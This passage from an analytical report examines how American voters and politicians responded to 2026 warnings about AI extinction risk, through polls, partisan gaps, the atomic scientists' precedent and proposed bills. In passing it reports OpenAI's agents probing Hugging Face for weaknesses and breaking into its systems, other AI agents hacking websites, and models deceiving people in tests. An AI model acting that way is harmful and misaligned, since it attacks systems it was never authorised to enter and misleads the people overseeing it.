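| 29 May–1 June 2026, YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 25–27 July 2026, YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| 13–15 September 2026, Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
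| 18–21 September 2026, YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap between the parties depends heavily on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the parties differed by 21 points in the share who were very concerned, almost as much as in YouGov's September poll. Including those who were somewhat concerned cut the gap to 11 points. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the milder answer, so counting only the strongest answer exaggerates how differently the parties see AI.

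There is little sign of a sudden partisan split over extinction. Democrats and Republicans were 9 points apart early in the year when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race. Harris and Trump voters were 10 points apart in September when Public First asked about AI. The questions were different and the groups slightly different, but a large majority of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

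The gap between the parties over the pace of AI widened from 5 points in June to 12 in July and 22 in late September. A poll the size of July's includes about 500 supporters of each party, so the gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the widening from June to July could easily be chance. The widening from June to late September is less likely to be chance, but that comparison relies on two pollsters, who may differ in whether they count independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

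The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% to 56% before the warnings and before Trump called them a hoax, and it was 54% in late September. Among Democrats, the share rose from 68% in July to 76%. If September widened the gap between the parties, it was mainly because Democrats became more worried, as liberals did on YouGov's question about extinction.

AP-NORC also found that Democrats and Republicans shared several priorities. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in each party, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats put more on the environment.

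### Why the cause is hard to assign

If YouGov had repeated its extinction question in late September and found 50% concerned, 5 points more than in the spring, that would not have shown that Amodei and Hubinger's warnings had an effect. Concern had already risen from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in spring 2026. Without any warnings, it would have reached about 49% by late September if it had kept rising at that rate, or about 46% at the slower rate seen since June 2025. Two polls of 1,100 people can also differ by 5 points through chance alone, so the result would have needed to be at least 51%, and perhaps 54%, to suggest something unusual. Even then, the warnings might not have been the cause.

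The usual solution is a control group, but there was none in September. Anyone with a phone could have heard the warnings, and people who missed them would make a poor control group because they differ from those who heard them in age, how closely they follow the news, and much else.

The warnings coincided with news about AI agents. On 16 September The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before breaking into its systems. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents," and CBS News asked about models acting on their own. By the time AP-NORC began interviewing, respondents might have been reacting to Amodei's essay, the agents or both. The distinction matters because the break-in gave the public evidence about AI beyond an executive's claims.

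The midterm elections were also seven weeks away. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races, so people were hearing about AI from candidates who had nothing to do with the warnings. Campaigning tends to remind voters which side they are on, which alone could have widened the party gap.

The effect of Trump's reply is equally hard to isolate, but Public First's poll might allow a rough test. Public First interviewed people on 13, 14 and 15 September, and Trump posted on the 14th. If the interviews were spread evenly, researchers could compare the Trump voters who answered on the first day with those who answered on the last. Political scientists use this method when an unexpected event interrupts a survey. But there would be only about 220 Trump voters on each day, so a fall in belief of less than about 9 points could be chance. People who answer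 on the first day may also differ from those who take until the third.

Finally, pollsters wrote new questions because extinction was in the news, so most of those questions had no earlier answers to compare with. Repeating an old question would have better measured whether opinion had changed, though the headline would have been duller.

### How the predictions did

The table sets September against the predictions drawn earlier from climate, vaccine and nuclear research.

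| Prediction | Evidence from 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people how many experts agree raises belief by 2 to 6 points | No prominent September warning gave such a figure, and the polls did not measure perceived consensus | Untested |
| People who hear a warning and a rebuttal believe it more than people who hear neither | Everyone could have heard both | Untested |
| A party gap appears only after leaders take opposite sides | Gap of 21 points in strong concern about AI by March; gap of about 10 on extinction before and after Trump's posts | Doubtful |
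| Company heads persuade liberals more than conservatives | Liberals' concern rose by 19 points since 2023, conservatives' did not rise | Fits, but other causes are possible |
| Most people who think extinction likely do not rank AI among their top issues | In June 27% thought it likely and 6% ranked AI in their top two | True in June, not measured again |

The third row offers some support to both sides. Trump's administration had long opposed regulating AI, so Republicans already had a cue about AI in general by March, and the party-cue account would predict a gap in general concern. It would also predict that Republicans became less worried after Trump called the danger a hoax. Such a change can be quick, as it was among Democrats asked about a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. But the share of Republicans who said AI is moving too fast fell by 2 points between July and late September 2026, well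 within the margin of error.

Perhaps two weeks was too short, or Republicans can think the danger is a hoax and still want AI to slow down because of jobs. Trump may also have less influence on this subject, since voters are unlikely to follow leaders whose judgment on it they doubt. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party.

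There are two possible explanations for the rise in Democrats' concern, and the evidence from September doesn't show which is right. Democrats may have believed the warnings, as liberals in the Engagious groups partly did when they heard the executives' names. Or they may have reacted against Trump, as Republicans became more skeptical about climate change after Democratic leaders spoke up for climate science. If they believed the warnings, their concern should have risen from 9 September, but if they were reacting against Trump, it should have risen only from 14 September. If YouGov finished its interviews with liberals before 8 September, neither explanation would account for the rise to 61%.

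The September polls could not properly test the rival explanation, that threatened values cause the divide, because they reported results by party, vote or age, not by people's views on regulation and authority. Harris and Trump voters differed slightly more over a pause (58% and 44% in favor) than over the risk (70% and 60%), which is consistent with some people accepting the danger but disliking the remedy. But the difference is small, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown would explain it equally well.

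The polls also did not measure whether the warnings made AI a more important issue to voters. Pollsters asked people how concerned they were and what the government should prioritize, without making them choose between AI and the cost of living. Protecting workers was about as popular as keeping AI under human control, and a respondent could name both. A late-September repeat of The Argument's June question about voters' top two issues would have shown whether hearing from Amodei, Hubinger and Trump within a week had changed the 6% figure.

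Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, would probably have counted as alarmed in most of these polls. He brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview can't show how the country feels, but research on nuclear war would lead one to expect people to fear extinction and feel unable to prevent it.

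A better test would follow the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It found no clear change in how many expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years (42%, then 39%), while opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Comparing each person's two answers, rather than treating the two rounds as separate samples, reduced the margin of error on the change in expected harm from 4.8 points to 3.7. It also shows which people changed their minds.

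The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, before *Pacing the Frontier* and the September warnings. If the center asks the same people the same questions again, it could see whether the Republicans who changed their answers were those who follow politics closely, and whether the Democrats who became more worried had been undecided or already leaning that way. It would still need to ask about extinction, in the same words each time.

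## How politicians and officials respond

Politicians began responding to the September 2026 warnings within days, before most of that month's polls had come out. They can learn things that voters never hear, and they have to think about rival countries and donors as well as the danger. A warning can therefore succeed with one group and fail with the other.

### Why politicians and voters respond differently

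Politicians can question scientists in person, while a member of the public may just see a headline and go back to work. In the week after the warnings, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, held a briefing with AI experts for his colleagues (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Heads of government also have to consider what other countries will do. Unlike voters who fear AI, they have to answer for what happens if China builds it first. Donald Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the event. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

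Donors and industry figures can reach politicians more easily than most people can. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) found that members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting if told that the constituents attending were donors. Trump reportedly changed his mind in May after calls from his adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). But some AI companies and investors now fund candidates who want strict safeguards, while others fund candidates who don't.

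Finally, politicians act on what they think voters want, which they often get wrong.

### What politicians think voters want

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014, asking them to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. In an earlier version of the research, which Good Authority summarized, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points and liberals by several. Neither campaigning nor elections seemed to correct these errors.

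One likely cause is that politicians hear from an unrepresentative sample of voters. Suppose that 8,600 of the 10,000 voters in a district want independent safety tests for AI and 1,400 don't. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents write to their representative, the office receives 86 letters in favor and 140 against, and doesn't hear from the other 9,774 voters.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional staffers also systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions, and that those who relied most on conservative and business groups for information were the least accurate.

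*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) draws on six surveys of ordinary people, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. Every group underestimated how many others accepted climate change and supported action, and people tended to assume that others shared their own views. Telling participants the true figures made them more supportive of climate policy.

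Researchers disagree about how generally elites overestimate the public's conservatism. On a Niskanen Center podcast, a researcher described a later study in which elites mostly assumed that the public agreed with them, with much less sign that they overestimated its conservatism overall.

Asking legislators to estimate voters' support for pausing AI development could distinguish the two explanations, because voters are divided on it. If politicians generally think voters are more conservative than they really are, legislators on both sides should underestimate support for a pause. If politicians mostly project their own views onto voters, those who want a pause should overestimate support for it. Researchers would need to poll voters in the same districts to measure actual support.

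Legislators could also wrongly assume that people who support AI safety standards will vote based on that issue. Most adults support such standards, but few voters rank AI among their top issues, so a senator who blocks a safety bill might disappoint most of the state and lose almost no votes.

### The atomic scientists, 1939–1946

The atomic scientists' warnings are the best precedent for AI researchers' warnings to governments. The scientists had built the bomb they were warning about, and several could reach a president.

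Franklin Roosevelt received two warnings from scientists about the atomic bomb and acted only on the one that urged him to get ahead of a rival. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which slowly grew into the Manhattan Project. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Winston Churchill separately and urged them to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before it was finished. They rejected the idea that September and agreed that Bohr should be investigated for possible leaks.

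In June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any international agreement would need. The Franck Report, as it became known, proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. It also warned of an arms race and estimated that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years.

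Stimson may never have read the report. That month, a panel of four other leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in the war. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Franck's group had predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb almost exactly but had no visible influence on the decision to use the American one. The disagreement among physicists made the group easier to ignore, though the government would probably have used the bomb anyway.

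After the war the scientists had more success with Congress. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. A House committee held one day of hearings, but had to hold another after scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested. The scientists formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, opened an office in Washington, explained nuclear physics to members of Congress, and recruited churches, unions and women's groups. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill for civilian control. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which created a commission of five civilians.

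The scientists probably caused the delay that stopped the May–Johnson bill, since Congress had been moving quickly before they objected. They deserve only part of the credit for the law that replaced it. Truman's budget officials disliked how little control the May–Johnson bill gave the president, and McMahon wanted a leading role on atomic energy. The scientists also did not get everything they wanted. The new law gave the military a formal liaison committee and allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to harm the country.

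The scientists failed to achieve their larger aim, international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer helped write a proposal, published in March 1946, for an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June, adding that no country should be able to veto punishment for cheating and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first, and the talks stalled by the end of the year. The scientists' ideas had become official American policy, but neither government would accept being temporarily weaker than the other.

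This history suggests that scientists can change domestic law even when the public knows little about the details, but that access to politicians is not enough when the solution requires trusting a rival country. AI researchers also have a harder case to make than the atomic scientists did after August 1945, when people already knew the bomb worked.

### Accepting the warning

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have gone furthest. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that they announced their plan after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. They did so at the beginning of September, several days before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the insiders' warnings can't have prompted the plan.

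They unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

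Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a less noticed provision that would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Current models can already deceive people in tests, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how the department defined those characteristics. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach."

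By early December there were three less sweeping proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
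| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organizations | Companies need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what *Pacing the Frontier* asked for in July. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time if the signers are right about how soon AI could automate its own research.

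The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That version would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The December version would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

Several other proposals also predated the September warnings, including a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a federal program to evaluate AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the warnings renewed interest in such bills. In their letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal cited AI agents hacking into public websites rather than estimates of the chance of extinction.

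Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, accepts the danger but wants to start with an international agreement. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that humans must always keep control of AI and that a tipping point could be near. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, in Business Quarter (2026), reports that he put these principles ahead of a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September.

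This makes sense for a country whose laws don't apply to most of the leading companies' laboratories, but it can also postpone the harder decisions. In November 1945 another British prime minister, Clement Attlee, joined Truman in calling for international control of atomic energy. Fourteen months later, with the talks deadlocked and American cooperation cut off, his government secretly decided to build its own bomb.

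### Racing China and distrusting the companies

Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax, told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation." Senator Ted Budd told Raw Story that there was no need to slow down because China wasn't slowing down, though he wanted engineers to focus on safety.

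The argument from competition doesn't show that the warnings are false. If superintelligence would escape anyone's control, the country that built it first would be no safer than the others. The argument is stronger if the danger is modest, or if the leading country would use its lead to be careful. It is also a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a month of testing before release.

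People who accept both the danger and the rivalry therefore ask for an agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for "basic inspections and safety standards" negotiated with Beijing. Sanders cited Reagan's treaty with Gorbachev. The failure of 1946 is less encouraging and suggests that each side would have to be able to check the other before giving anything up.

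Distrust of AI companies has led to opposite responses. Ted Cruz and Rick Scott took the companies' interest in regulation as a reason to dismiss the warnings. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies demanded regulation in a letter to Senate leaders, arguing that AI poses "plausibly existential risks" and that the companies can't be trusted to set their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

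In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked, and both sides could use it in their arguments. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Republicans for and against Trump

More than a dozen Republican legislators told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America." Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said anyone calling the danger a hoax should look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about AI becoming something like "an independent species."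 Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew also disagreed with Trump. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy defended Congress's right to regulate.

These statements differ a lot. Kennedy described the loss of human control, while Norman said only that the concerns weren't a hoax. A dozen or so is around 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, though MS NOW didn't interview all of them.

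Johnson stood by Trump. He said the president was only rejecting the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years, and suggested that the alarm was related to the coming election. Cruz, Scott and Budd also dismissed the warnings. Outside Congress, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas broke with Trump over data centers, saying that the companies building them had dug their own grave (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). We can infer little about his views on extinction from this complaint.

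### Statements and enacted rules

Congress had passed none of these AI safety bills by 4 December. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week the House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs, then recessed until after the election.

The White House did more than Trump's posts suggest, though nearly all of it was voluntary. In June, three months before the September warnings, Trump signed a narrower version of the order he had dropped in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Its stated purpose was protection against cyberattacks.

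On 29 September, two weeks after Trump's "hoax" posts, his administration announced another order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies face no legal penalty for missing the dates.

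Even so, Trump's administration is asking companies to prepare for a danger he says is imaginary. Hashim and his colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing rules would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. So politicians' statements can understate what officials are doing, as well as exaggerate it.

On 18 September Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The order is binding on state agencies, but the law already existed. The warnings plausibly contributed to the faster timetable and perhaps to the White House accord, although the Hugging Face breach and other hacking by AI agents gave both governments another reason to act.

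### Polls or access to experts?

Americans were already gloomy about AI in the spring, but Congress became noticeably busier on the issue only in September, when insiders spoke out. This timing suggests that polls alone did not move politicians, though the approaching election may have made them more attentive to opinions that voters had held for months.

Polls also explain little about which politicians moved. Tillis and Budd both represent North Carolina, so their voters' views can't explain why one rejected Trump's "hoax" claim and the other dismissed the warnings. Neither was on the ballot in November, nor were Cramer, Kennedy and Hawley on one side or Cruz and Scott on the other.

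Tillis referred to what the companies had seen, which suggests that information from experts mattered to him. But he was also retiring, so Trump could not punish him by backing a primary challenger. Cramer, who mentioned how unpopular Trump's position was, is the clearest example of a politician responding to public opinion.

Access to experts does not fully explain how politicians respond. Sanders had already called for a ban when he held his briefing, so he may have sought out experts because he was worried, rather than become worried by talking to them. Trump has more access to AI company leaders than almost any voter or legislator, yet he rejected their warnings. He also listens to Sacks, who told him something different. Which experts politicians trust seems to matter more than how many they meet.

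Party explains how politicians respond to binding rules better than polls or access do. In the September polls, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, yet only one Republican legislator has signed on to any of the three main bills. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late-September survey in which voters' opposition to building superintelligence reached 58%, but that opposition has not brought the Sanders–Casar ban any closer to a vote.

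A randomized experiment could test how polls and private briefings affect legislators. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a randomly chosen half of New Mexico's state representatives the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Those who received the results were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Researchers could divide America's roughly 7,400 state legislators into four groups and offer them a district poll on AI, a private briefing with AI researchers who disagree with one another, both, or neither. If 10% of legislators would otherwise sponsor an AI safety bill, researchers could detect a rise to about 13% with groups of that size.
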